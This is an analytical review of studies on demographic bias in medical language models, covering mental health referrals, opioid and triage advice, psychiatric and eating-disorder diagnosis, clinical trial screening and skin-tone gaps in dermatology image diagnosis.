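*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, a newer model, did no better on the same four questions about 500 emergency cases with 32 labels. For several sexual and gender minority labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. GPT-5 also rated several marginalised groups as more urgent while recommending less advanced testing for them.

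A rate of 100% means the symptoms no longer affected the answer. GPT-5's answers may have followed a general policy of screening everyone in these groups, which some doctors might defend as preventive care. But the answer would not help a clinician decide whether a particular patient needed an assessment.

The pattern was even clearer in OpenEvidence, a tool that many US doctors use to look up clinical information. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* reports its responses to 100 emergency cases with 20 labels. Its advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across labels, but it recommended mental health screening in 9% of answers about unlabelled patients, 22% to 24% for transgender patients, 47% for Black transgender women and 78% to 87% for homeless patients. OpenEvidence bases its answers on published medical literature, but that evidently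 does not prevent this kind of bias. If articles about homelessness often discuss mental illness, searching them might even increase the bias.

### The same referral question in gastroenterology and dizziness

If the question determines the bias, mental health referrals should vary in the same direction in other fields too. Levartovsky and colleagues asked ten models whether a patient's bowel disease was functional, meaning no visible damage explains the symptoms. They also asked whether the patient needed further tests, an endoscopy (a camera examination of the gut) or a mental health referral.

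The large and frequent differences were again in mental health. Compared with the control, the odds ratio for a referral was 1.63 for Black homeless patients, 1.50 for Black transgender women, 1.49 for low-income patients and 1.48 for unemployed patients. The researchers also charted odds ratios for endoscopy, but their discussion does not name any group whose endoscopy advice differed.

These odds ratios seem smaller than the emergency figures, but the two cannot be compared because the study's text does not give the referral rate for the control.

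Tessler and colleagues asked twelve models about the cause of a patient's dizziness, where the patient should go next, brain imaging, a bedside examination of balance and eye movements, and mental health referral. They report the differences in percentage points. Answers about mental health referral again varied most, but in the opposite direction.

| Patient | OpenEvidence, emergency cases | Gastroenterology, odds ratio against control | Dizziness, change from control |
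|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless | 78% to 87%, control 9% | higher odds for all races | −7.7 points |
| Black and homeless | within the range above | 1.63 | −9.1 points |
| Black transgender woman | 47%, control 9% | 1.50 | −12.2 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The 95% confidence interval for homeless patients with dizziness runs from −9.5 to −5.9 points, and the interval for Black homeless patients in gastroenterology runs from 1.33 to 1.99, so neither includes zero difference. The setting does not explain the reversal either, because the dizziness cases were also set in an emergency department.

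Advice on imaging also reversed between the two studies. In the emergency study, models recommended less testing for low-income patients, but in the dizziness study they recommended brain imaging for these patients 4.0 percentage points more often than for the control.

The starting rate may be one cause. A drop of 12.2 points is only possible if the models referred at least 12.2% of the control patients with dizziness. OpenEvidence recommended screening for 9% of its control patients, so its rate could not have fallen that far. Anxiety can cause dizziness, and if the models often suggested it for unlabelled patients, adding a label could have lowered the rate further than it could for back pain.

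The complaint may also change what a label suggests. In a patient with dizziness, homelessness might lead a model toward physical causes such as head injury, alcohol or poor nutrition. In a patient with long-standing bowel trouble, it might suggest stress. This is a guess, but it would fit the higher rate of brain imaging for low-income patients. The studies also used different sets of models, and an average over twelve models can hide some with the opposite effect.

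The reversal rules out the strong form of the view, that the specialty makes no difference when the question is the same. It is consistent with a weaker form, in which the question helps predict how large a bias will be, but not which patients it will affect or how. A dizziness clinic that relied on the emergency results would check whether its model refers homeless patients too often, when it might be referring them too rarely.

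The dizziness study also supports the reasoning behind this view. Demographic differences were largest when the diagnosis was ambiguous and shrank when the vignette contained clearer diagnostic information. The specialty and the question stayed the same, so the uncertainty of the case must have some effect of its own.

### Opioids, stress and risk in acute pain

The pain study allows an even closer comparison because it includes several kinds of question about the same patients. Half of its 1,000 cases involved cancer pain, and half involved acute pain from other causes, such as appendicitis, kidney stones and injuries. The results for the non-cancer cases are below.

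| Model output | Control | Lowest group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid recommended | 37.7% | 35.7% (middle-income) | 41.0% (Black and homeless) |
| Anxiety treatment needed | 35% | 33% (heterosexual) | 39% (Black and homeless) |
| Psychological stress affects the pain | 49% | 39% (White) | 84% (Black and homeless) |
| Risk score, up to about 10 | 2.84 | 2.52 (high-income) | 4.27 (homeless) |

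Opioid advice varied by about 5 percentage points between groups, while the judgement about stress varied by 45. The control rates were 38% and 49%, which left room for both to rise or fall, so a starting rate near 0% or 100% cannot explain the difference.

Opioid advice may have moved so little because most cases were clear-cut. A model might nearly always recommend an opioid for a major injury and never for a sprain, so that a label could change only the borderline cases. Omar and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.73 for Black homeless patients. If every case had started with a 37.7% chance of an opioid, that would have raised the rate by about 13 points, but it rose by only 3.3 points. Both figures can be right if most cases were clear-cut, because the regression behind the odds ratio compares versions of the same case. A reader who saw only the odds ratio would greatly overestimate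 the number of patients affected.

The result for anxiety treatment counts against a simple version of this view. Deciding whether a patient in pain needs treatment for anxiety is also a judgement about mental health, yet the answers varied by only 6 points. The question about stress differs because a patient's social circumstances are direct evidence for the answer. Losing one's home is stressful, so some of the increase for homeless patients is reasonable. The gap between 39% for White patients and 49% for patients of unstated race is harder to justify.

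The models gave almost identical pain scores to every group, but each vignette already included the patient's own rating from 0 to 10, which a model could have repeated. The test therefore does not show how the models would judge pain in a patient who had not given a number.

Risk scores varied more. Each score was the average of three ratings: the risk of addiction, the risk that the patient was seeking drugs, and 10 minus the patient's expected compliance with treatment. Expected compliance fell from 7.39 for the control to 4.66 for homeless patients. That drop accounts for almost two thirds of the rise in their risk score, and the other two ratings account for the rest.

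The models' opioid advice looks inconsistent with their risk scores. A doctor who thought a patient was at high risk of misusing opioids would normally be more reluctant to prescribe them. Low-income patients fit this pattern, with raised risk scores and lower odds of an opioid recommendation (an odds ratio of 0.78), but homeless patients had the highest risk scores and also higher odds of a recommendation. The models apparently answered the questions about risk and treatment separately, associating the same label with different things in each.

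Cancer pain provides another test because its guidelines are more settled. If guidelines reduce bias, opioid advice should vary less between patient groups in the cancer cases. The regression results mostly fit this prediction, since the odds ratios for many groups moved closer to 1. But the raw rates ranged from 77.2% for non-binary patients to 84.8% for Black homeless patients, a spread of 7.7 points compared with 5.3 in the non-cancer cases. This study's evidence that guidelines protect patients from bias is therefore mixed.

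### A study that found no racial or sex difference

Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in an earlier study, *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*. They took 40 real cases of abdominal pain, back pain, headache or muscle and joint pain from a hospital database, made twelve versions of each by combining six racial or ethnic groups with two sexes, and gave all 480 to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Neither race nor sex affected the models' pain ratings or their choice, timing and dose of opioids.

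The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly tested different attributes. Young and colleagues did not test housing, income, sexual orientation or gender identity, which produced most of the differences in the pain study. Comparing labels that differ only in race gives an estimate of the effect of race alone in the pain study. Among homeless patients, the odds ratio for an opioid was 1.73 for Black patients and 1.61 for White ones. Among gay and lesbian patients, the ratios were 1.31 and 1.21. In these groups, the odds were therefore only 7% or 8% higher for Black patients than for White ones. If an odds ratio of 1.73 corresponds to a difference of 3.3 percentage points, a 7% or 8% increase in the odds corresponds to about 0.4 points.

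Young and colleagues could not have detected such a small difference. If a model makes a recommendation in a third of cases and all the answers are independent, comparing 240 men with 240 women has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 percentage points. With two racial groups of 80 patients each, the gap would have to be about 21 points for the same chance. Comparing the versions of each case in pairs could have detected smaller gaps, but the researchers report simple tests of association. The pain study, by comparison, had 5,000 answers for each label in each half, from 500 cases and ten models.

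| Feature | Young and colleagues | Pain study by Omar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40, from real hospital notes | 1,000, written by a model |
| Attributes | Race and sex | Race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income, housing and combinations |
| Comparison | Between groups | Against an unlabelled control |
| Models | 2 | 10 |
| Task | Rate the pain and write a full pain plan | Answer ten fixed questions |
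| Result for opioids | No difference | Differences of a few points, largest for homeless patients |

Real notes may also have reduced the differences, because they usually contain more detail than a short invented case, and detail weakened the effect of labels in the dizziness study. However, the format of the task is evidence against the view. Young and colleagues asked for a complete pain plan, a much more open request than choosing from a list of eight treatments, and still found no difference.

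The choice of model mattered more than race or sex. Gemini's odds of recommending a strong opioid were about twice GPT-4's. The abstract also describes Gemini as more likely to call pain severe, but the odds ratio it gives is 0.57, which indicates the reverse. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* confirms that GPT-4 most often rated pain "severe" and Gemini "moderate".

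Young and colleagues conclude that language models could help doctors treat pain more equally, but their results support only the narrower claim that two models from 2024 had no large racial or sex bias in this task. Another study from the same year, led by Adam Rodman of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, concluded that AI may perpetuate racial bias in pain care, according to Anesthesiology News' *AI in Healthcare Perpetuates Race-Based Pain Treatment Bias* (2025). Rodman's team examined how models assess pain rather than which drugs they recommend. Young and colleagues also asked for pain ratings, so this difference may not explain the disagreement.

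### Open judgements outside mental health

Almost all the large differences so far concern mental health, so they could reflect a stereotype about mental illness rather than a weakness in open judgements. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* helps to separate these two explanations. In this study, nine models rated invented patients for 58 real trials on a scale from 1 to 5, again with 33 labels and a control.

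Clinical trials have written rules about who can join, and most demographic labels changed the eligibility rating by less than 0.05 points. Describing the patient as homeless lowered it by 0.12 points, but lowered the rating of whether the patient would stick to the treatment by 0.60 and the rating of whether the patient had the resources to take part by 0.72.

These results support the view in a field unrelated to psychiatry. They also suggest a more precise version of it, because labels had the largest effect on questions where social circumstances look like evidence, such as compliance, resources, stress and mental health. Labels barely changed the models' ratings of risks and benefits, although weighing risks against benefits is a judgement too. A homeless patient may find it harder to attend appointments, so part of the difference may be accurate. But the difference can still keep that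 patient out of a trial that would have paid for transport.

A study of epilepsy shows that models can be biased in both diagnosis and treatment. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, gave six models two short cases, each with a wealthy and a poor version of the patient. In the diagnostic case, the patient had repeated attacks of shaking and loss of consciousness, but normal brain scans and brain-wave recordings. The models diagnosed epilepsy in 58% of runs when the patient was a male banker from Texas and 13% when the patient was an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. In the treatment case, the rate of correct answers differed by 25 percentage points between the two versions.

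Normal test results made the diagnosis uncertain, so a large gap is consistent with the arithmetic. But the study used only two vignettes, which differed in sex, nationality, job and clothing. It shows that a model can treat two extreme descriptions very differently, but not which detail was responsible or how models handle epilepsy in general.

### Triage with five levels instead of two

Triage is the clearest example of a decision that follows rules, and in the emergency studies, models' triage decisions hardly changed with patient demographics. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) found much more variation using a finer scale in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They asked ten open models to assign children to one of the five urgency levels that US emergency departments use. They added one line about the child's background to each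 of 352 real cases and told the models to ignore such information.

The text version of MedGemma 27B, one of Google's medical models, changed its answer in 72% of cases after the researchers added a line about race or language, and in 55% it moved the child by more than one triage level. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 53% of cases. A small Qwen model that the researchers had trained further on triage cases changed its answer in less than 5%.

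A scale with only "urgent" and "non-urgent" would hide many of these changes, because a child can move between two urgent levels without changing category. Part of the apparent stability of triage in the emergency studies may therefore come from the answer options.

However, most of these changes are not demographic bias. The untrained Qwen model changed its answer for 16% of children when the added line described them as White and 19% when it described them as Black, so almost any extra line could alter the result. The researchers did not test a neutral line, such as the day of the week, which would have shown how often an added line changes the answer regardless of its content. Most of the models gave identical answers when the same case was repeated, but only because the researchers had switched off random word choice.

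The direction of the changes matters more than their number, as the housing results show. The untrained Qwen model changed its answer for about 18% of children whether the line mentioned stable housing or homelessness. Nearly all the changes for stable housing rated the child as less urgent, while most of those for homelessness rated the child as more urgent. A child with a stable home could therefore wait longer than a homeless child with the same symptoms, and comparing only the total number of changes would miss this difference.

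## Psychiatry, where decisions rest heavily on judgement

If models are most biased when the clinical facts leave a question open, psychiatry should be among the worst-affected specialties. A cardiologist can check a suspected heart attack with an ECG and a blood test, but no laboratory test confirms depression or schizophrenia. Psychiatrists depend on what patients tell them and on their own impressions, which they compare with the criteria in a manual such as the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's list of mental disorders. They often disagree, and Fong (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models*, describes agreement between mental health practitioners as poor to moderate.

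Psychiatry also has a long record of racial differences in diagnosis, which a model could have learned from the field's writing.

### Race and schizophrenia in human diagnosis

The best-documented racial difference in psychiatric diagnosis is in schizophrenia. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) combined 55 US studies and found that the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black people as for White people. If a clinic gave the diagnosis to 10% of its White patients, that ratio would mean about 21% of its Black patients received it.

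Researchers disagree about how much of this gap is misdiagnosis. van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, put the overall odds ratio at 2.07. If clinicians' loose judgement were the whole cause, structured interviews with fixed questions should remove the gap. The odds ratio was lower in studies that used them, at 1.77, but the difference was not statistically significant. van der Ven, Olino and colleagues argue that diagnostic bias alone cannot explain the gap, partly because Black Americans also report slightly more psychotic experiences in surveys. Mark Olfson, an investigator on a national household study, told Psychiatric Times in *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2026) that the study's gap between Black and White adults was no longer significant after adjustment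 for neighbourhood disadvantage. He still warns that clinicians diagnose schizophrenia too readily in Black patients with symptoms of depression or trauma.

One experiment shows how hard the causes are to separate. According to Healio's *Schizophrenia diagnoses confounded by race* (2012), Michael Gara and colleagues collected records and interview transcripts from 241 Black, 220 White and 149 Latino patients, all with significant mood symptoms. Editors removed references to race before experts made their own diagnoses. Black patients still had 2.7 times the odds of being diagnosed with a schizophrenia-type disorder, as Psychiatric News reported in *Race affects diagnosis of schizophrenia* (2012). Either the patients' symptoms differed, or the interviewers had already recorded them differently.

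A language model that reads such notes could reproduce the gap without being given the patient's race. It might also infer the patient's race, since Ahsan and colleagues cite evidence that models can do so from clinical notes that do not mention it. A counterfactual test would miss any bias already in the notes, because both versions of the case contain the same description of the symptoms.

### Ten cases and four models

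Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, tested whether a patient's race changes a model's psychiatric advice. They wrote ten cases, two each for schizophrenia, depression, anxiety, eating disorders and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each case had three versions: one with no mention of race, one with a name common among Black Americans, and one with the same name and a statement that the patient was African American.

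The researchers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3, for a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the 120 outputs and scored them for bias from 0 to 3, where 3 was the most biased.

Treatment advice was more biased than diagnosis. Most bias scores for diagnosis were 1.5 or lower, according to the news summary *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* (2025). In the schizophrenia and anxiety cases, most models scored 2.0 or higher for treatment, TechTarget reported in *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs*. NewMes-15 had the most bias overall and Gemini the least.

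In one ADHD case, ChatGPT and NewMes-15 recommended medication when the case did not mention race, but not when it described the patient as African American. Medication is a standard treatment for ADHD, so omitting it could leave a patient without effective care. In depression cases, Claude suggested guardianship, a legal arrangement in which someone else makes decisions for the patient, only when the case stated the patient's race.

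These examples are worrying, but the study is too small to show how often this happens. In a review of the paper in *Generative AI*, the psychiatrist Gershengoren (2025) points out that the researchers collected only one response for each version of a case. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the difference between versions was chance. With two cases per diagnosis, each model's result for schizophrenia rests on six outputs.

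Gershengoren also notes that the scores depend on expert opinion, although the two raters agreed closely, and that the versions without a stated race may have contained other hints of it. The study had no White patients for comparison, so some of the changes could have come from mentioning any race at all, much as the label "heterosexual" changed the models' output in the emergency study.

The schizophrenia cases also could not show whether a model overdiagnoses schizophrenia in Black patients, the error human clinicians are best known for, because the patients in those cases did have schizophrenia. A better test would use Black and White versions of a patient with severe depression and hallucinations, and count how often the model diagnoses schizophrenia in each version.

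### A larger test on eating disorders

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) used many more vignettes but covered only one main condition, anorexia nervosa. Half of the 1,152 vignettes described a clear case, with severe weight loss and a fear of gaining weight, and the other half were ambiguous. Each vignette opened with the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, age, income, fluency in English and place of residence. The researchers varied these six attributes in every combination and asked ten models from five companies to name the single most likely diagnosis.

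The models diagnosed anorexia almost every time in the clear cases, whoever the patient was, but in the ambiguous cases the diagnosis varied greatly with how the patient was described.

| Patient in an ambiguous case | Anorexia | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latino | 7.4% | 71% |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |
| Male | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Female | 17.5% | 37.4% |
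| High income | 27.2% | 40.4% |
| Low income | 20.1% | 46.1% |

The 15% for Asian patients can be calculated from the other figures because the four groups were the same size. Limited English had a small effect, and the study detected no effect from living in a city.

In McCalla and colleagues' study, Black patients got a depression diagnosis about two and a half times as often as White patients. McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as over six times more likely to get the diagnosis, but that figure is the odds ratio (6.09).

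This effect ran in the same direction in every model but varied in strength. The odds ratio ranged from 2.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to 11.72 for Mistral Large. Newer or larger models were not reliably less biased. Randomness explains little of the difference, because eight of the models gave the same diagnosis 97.5% of the time when the researchers reran a sample of vignettes at a slightly lower temperature. Even if all the changes were in the ambiguous half of that sample, only about 5% of the diagnoses in that half would have changed.

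### What the racial averages hide

The averages combine very different results for men and women. None of the ten models diagnosed depression in a White woman in 720 attempts, so White men must have received the diagnosis about half the time for the overall figure to be 24.8%. The other shares below are estimates from the study's odds ratios for men and its overall rates.

| Group | Men diagnosed with depression | Women diagnosed with depression |
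|---|---|---|
| White | about 50% | 0% |
| Black | about 35% | about 90% |
| Latino | about 95% | about 50% |
| Asian | about 15% | about 15% |

Black men were less likely than White men to be diagnosed with depression, so the sixfold odds for Black patients come entirely from women. A clinic that relied on the average would wrongly expect Black men to be diagnosed more often than White men.

The zero for White women is also surprisingly extreme. Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed depression in 62% of ambiguous vignettes overall, which means about 71% of those not about White women. There is no familiar stereotype that White women do not get depressed, and the models otherwise agreed with each other only moderately.

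A difference in the clinical text could produce such a result. Among the paper's examples of ambiguous wording, some patients continue to worry about gaining weight, which suggests anorexia, while another denies any preoccupation with food or weight, which suggests depression. McCalla and colleagues report that matched vignettes had identical clinical text and that every group got the same three writing styles. If so, the description of the patient caused the differences. The vignettes are public, so other researchers can check whether each group had the same mix of symptoms. Until someone does, the exact sizes of the racial effects deserve some caution.

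Instructing the models to name one diagnosis probably enlarged the effects too, because a forced choice can turn a slight preference into the same answer every time. McCalla and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking for several possible diagnoses with a confidence level for each. They also tested fairly old models. They left out GPT-5, which was already available, and could not get reliable access to Gemini.

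The results only partly match the history of human diagnosis. The models diagnosed anorexia less often in poor patients, which fits the stereotype of anorexia as an illness of affluent girls. But they diagnosed it less often in women than in men, which contradicts that stereotype. Although clinicians have tended to overlook depression in Black patients, the models diagnosed it in almost all Black women. If the models learned these patterns from psychiatric writing, they did not simply copy its best-known errors.

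### Tests with smaller or no differences

In a broader study, Pendse and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 97 DSM-5 training cases, changing names, pronouns and descriptions to suggest 39 demographic groups. GPT-4o, the most accurate, named at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, but it was higher for women and lower for non-binary patients.

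GPT-4o also added diagnoses that were not in the answer key in 70.3% of cases, and some of these did vary by race. It diagnosed antisocial behaviour and cultural bereavement (grief at the loss of one's homeland or culture) only in patients of colour. It also used words like "disruptive" more often for Black men. An unjustified label can stay with a patient for years, even if the list also contains the right diagnosis. A study that scored only whether the correct answer appeared would have missed these differences.

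Tests for sex bias have mixed results. *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues, 2025) varied the sex of the patient and the patient's partner in 30 published descriptions of patients with anorexia or bulimia. ChatGPT-4 rated the severity of the eating disorder at 5.65 for men and 5.61 for women, with no significant difference by sexual orientation. The severity scale ends at 6, so the ratings had little room to rise. The patients also had an established diagnosis, so the result is consistent with the clear cases in the anorexia study. ChatGPT-4 rated men's mental quality of life somewhat lower, at 12.8 compared with 15.1 for women.

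In a study of ADHD, changing the answer options changed the result. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, asked GPT-4o to match sentences about ADHD symptoms, adapted from Reddit posts, with "women", "men" or an irrelevant word, "basketball". In another version, the model chose between names such as Kristin and Shawn. With the words "women" and "men", GPT-4o generally leaned towards women more than the figures from a large group of adult patients would justify. With names, its choices ranged from nearly even to close to those figures.

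Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suspect that developers' efforts to reduce bias make models overcorrect when a question mentions gender directly. If they are right, the unanimous "female" labels for psychiatry in the sex-guessing test may be partly due to the words "male" and "female" in the question. Repeating the test with names instead of those words would check this.

Most of the evidence on depression concerns which groups models associate with it, rather than what care they recommend. Ahsan and colleagues found that OLMo, a small open model, estimated a higher average risk of depression for women than for men from hospital notes. In Keough's simulated depression questionnaires, demographic attributes accounted for about 70% of the variation between the average scores, and the choice of model for only 1.5%. However, the models had little other information, so demographics would probably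 account for much less if patients described actual symptoms.

Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles, has developed an AI therapist that talks to patients through a virtual reality headset. In more than 400 simulated conversations about anxiety or depression, its tone did not differ significantly with the patient's age, sex, race, ethnicity or income. This result does not conflict with the differences in treatment plans, because a therapist can give some patients worse advice in the same tone.

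Research on suicide risk and substance misuse has concentrated on whether models detect the danger. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on vignettes based on 180 people's accounts of past experiences. Both models identified the type of risk with high accuracy, though suicide risk was harder for them to identify than substance misuse or partner violence. Only ten of the 52 people in the suicide and self-harm group were Black, too few for a reliable comparison by race. The lack of a large counterfactual test is a serious gap, because a biased error in this area could be more dangerous than anywhere else in psychiatry.

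Real patient records can reveal accuracy gaps that invented vignettes miss. The Chinese study *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* found that models were less accurate for adolescents and young adults than for older patients. This gap may reflect differences in illness rather than bias. Young people have different illnesses, often at an early stage, and the researchers could not compare cases that differed only in the patient's age.

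### Whether ambiguity is the cause

The usual explanation for bias in psychiatry is that symptoms often leave the right answer unclear, and a model relies more on the patient's race or sex when they do.

The anorexia study supports the first part of this argument. The patient's description did not affect its models' answers in clear cases but strongly affected them in ambiguous ones. The dizziness study found the same pattern outside psychiatry. *MentalBench* (2026), a test with 24,750 invented psychiatric cases, found that models recall the DSM-5 criteria well but have trouble distinguishing similar disorders, so ambiguous cases are hard for them.

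In the ten-case study, Bouguettaya and colleagues found that treatment varied more than diagnosis. This result is harder to explain, because diagnosis should vary more if psychiatry is biased because its diagnoses are uncertain.

The two studies may be consistent, because the diagnoses in those ten cases were arguably not uncertain. Each case represented a particular disorder, and a typical description of schizophrenia is easy to recognise, though the choice between drugs, talking therapy and social support may still have been open. In the anorexia study, the diagnosis was deliberately made uncertain, and it changed. But this explanation changes the argument, because bias would then depend on how uncertain a particular question is, and psychiatry would have no special problem with a textbook case.

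The scoring method might also have exaggerated the real contrast between diagnosis and treatment, which scored higher. A diagnosis is a few words long, while a treatment plan can contain a dozen recommendations, any of which might differ between versions. Raters therefore had more chances to object to something in the plans, and random variation between runs would have added to the differences. A fairer comparison would ask one yes-or-no question about diagnosis and one about treatment, and repeat each many times.

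Neither reply explains the most troubling examples. Whether to offer medication for ADHD is usually clear, and few psychiatrists would consider a step as drastic as guardianship for ordinary depression. If those results recur in repeated runs, the models must have linked race to particular treatments strongly enough to override standard advice.

Ambiguity also cannot explain the direction of a bias. In the anorexia study, the models were given the same uncertain symptoms but diagnosed depression in most Latino men and anorexia in nearly half of Asian patients. Ambiguity allowed the patient's description to affect the diagnosis, but the models must have learned what to associate with each group.

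### Whether psychiatry is the most biased specialty

Psychiatry's reputation as the most biased specialty is unproven. The studies that tested psychiatry alongside other specialties measured how models guessed the patient's sex or worded explanations. None used the same questions to compare the care models recommend for psychiatric patients and, for example, heart patients. Studies of referrals from other departments, such as the gastroenterology study by Levartovsky and colleagues, examine which patients a model would send for a mental health assessment, but not how it treats them once they are in psychiatric care.

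Comparing results from separate studies does not solve the problem, because the studies' cases differ in ambiguity. McCalla and colleagues wrote half of their vignettes to be ambiguous, while many of the cases in the pain study had a clear answer. This may explain why the odds ratio for depression in Black patients was 6.09, while the odds of an opioid differed by only 7% or 8% between Black and White patients in the pain study. A set of deliberately ambiguous chest pain cases might produce odds ratios as large as the one for depression.

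## Dermatology and the view that missing data causes the gap

A model can do worse for some patients without having learned any stereotype about them. If its training data included few examples of a disease in those patients, it will recognise the disease in them less often. On this view, bias is greatest in the specialties where examples of certain patients are scarcest.

Missing data makes a model's answers less accurate, with errors in any direction, and the loss of accuracy should shrink as developers add examples. A stereotype instead pushes answers in a particular direction, such as towards anxiety when a woman has chest pain. Many heart trials include few women, but dermatology is the clearest candidate for a gap caused by missing data because the same disease can look very different on light and dark skin. Inflammation that is red on light skin may look purple, grey or brown on dark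 skin. One form of melanoma, an aggressive skin cancer, grows on the palms, soles or nails and accounts for a larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin.

Doctors also tend to be less accurate on dark skin. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on dark skin in 11 studies, higher in three and no different in two. Some studies found equal or better accuracy on dark skin for lupus and for ringworm of the scalp, possibly because doctors see these diseases more often in patients with dark skin, which would fit the scarcity view. But none of the studies took place where most patients have dark skin, so they cannot show whether the gap comes from lack of practice or from diseases being harder to see on dark skin.

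### What the Fitzpatrick scale measures

Most tests sort images by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (very light) to VI (very dark) that dates from 1975. The scale is based on how easily skin burns and tans. According to *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, it was originally meant for setting doses of ultraviolet light for treatment.

The scale does not measure race. In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people, divided evenly across the six types. All 33 people with types I to III were White. The ten with type IV included four White people, two Black people, one Asian person and one American Indian person. Of the 21 with types V and VI, 17 were Black, three were Asian and one was White. A model that fails on dark skin would therefore fail some patients of several races, and breaking down its results by race alone would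 make the gap between skin types harder to see.

The Fitzpatrick scale is also a poor measure of skin colour. When Weir and colleagues measured skin with a colorimeter, an instrument that records colour directly, each Fitzpatrick type covered a wide range of shades. The Monk scale, a chart of ten skin shades, matched the measurements somewhat better. Fitzpatrick labels assigned from photographs are even worse. Annotators who saw only close-up images chose the same type as the in-person assessment 55.8% of the time overall, and only 36.1% for type IV.

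Wrong skin-tone labels mix light and dark skin within a group, which usually makes a real gap look smaller. Weir and colleagues saw a sign of this when they ran a melanoma-detection program on harmless lesions. Its risk scores differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types.

### How few images show dark skin

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) cites a count in which skin types V and VI make up only 10.5% of the skin images in medical textbooks. Public image collections can be even less balanced. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) used Milk10K, a collection of 5,240 skin lesions sorted into six skin tones. Only 111 lesions (2.1%) were in the two darkest classes, and only six of those were in the darkest. *Beyond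 the Surface* tested GPT-4 on 200 images, none of them from patients with skin type V or VI.

Most public skin images have no skin-type label, so nobody can check the balance of skin types among them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that only 2.1% of the images in one assessment of datasets had such a label.

The shortage is worse for any single disease. Suppose a collection has 10,000 images, of which 10.5% show dark skin and 3% show melanoma. If melanoma were equally common in the images of dark and lighter skin, the collection would have about 32 images of melanoma on dark skin. If it were a tenth as common in the images of dark skin, there would be about three.

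These figures describe textbooks and public collections. The companies keep their training images as secret as their training text, so a shortage in those images is only an assumption, though a reasonable one.

### Tests on photographs

The skin-tone gap existed before language models. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled studies of earlier programs that only classified images. In cancer detection, AUROC is the chance that a program gives a random cancer a higher risk score than a random harmless lesion. It was 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI.

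Most tests of newer models use the Diverse Dermatology Images collection, or DDI, from Stanford University. It contains 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, divided almost evenly among Fitzpatrick skin types I–II, III–IV and V–VI. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Patel Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o 324 of these images and asked for three ranked diagnoses. Its accuracy in identifying melanoma was 71% for types I–II (95% confidence interval 62% to 78%) and 42% for types V–VI (30% to 54%).

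The model named melanoma first for 100% of the melanomas on the lightest skin and 43% of those on the darkest. These percentages are much less certain because both groups were probably very small. The reported intervals (57% to 100% and 16% to 75%) are consistent with five melanomas on the lightest skin and seven on the darkest.

The accuracy gap must therefore come mostly from lesions that were not melanoma. The interval for types V–VI is consistent with a sample of about 65 images, of which the model got about 38 wrong. At most four of those errors could be missed melanomas, so the rest would be false alarms. A model that had learned the stereotype that dark-skinned people do not get melanoma would miss melanomas instead. These errors look more like a failure to read the images, as the scarcity view predicts.

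Shah and Agarwal tested ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and three skin apps on 102 DDI images. ChatGPT correctly diagnosed 10 of 34 lesions on the lightest skin and 6 of 34 on the darkest. Its cancer detection rate was 52.9% in both groups. In one example, it mistook Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer, on dark skin for a dark mark left by inflammation.

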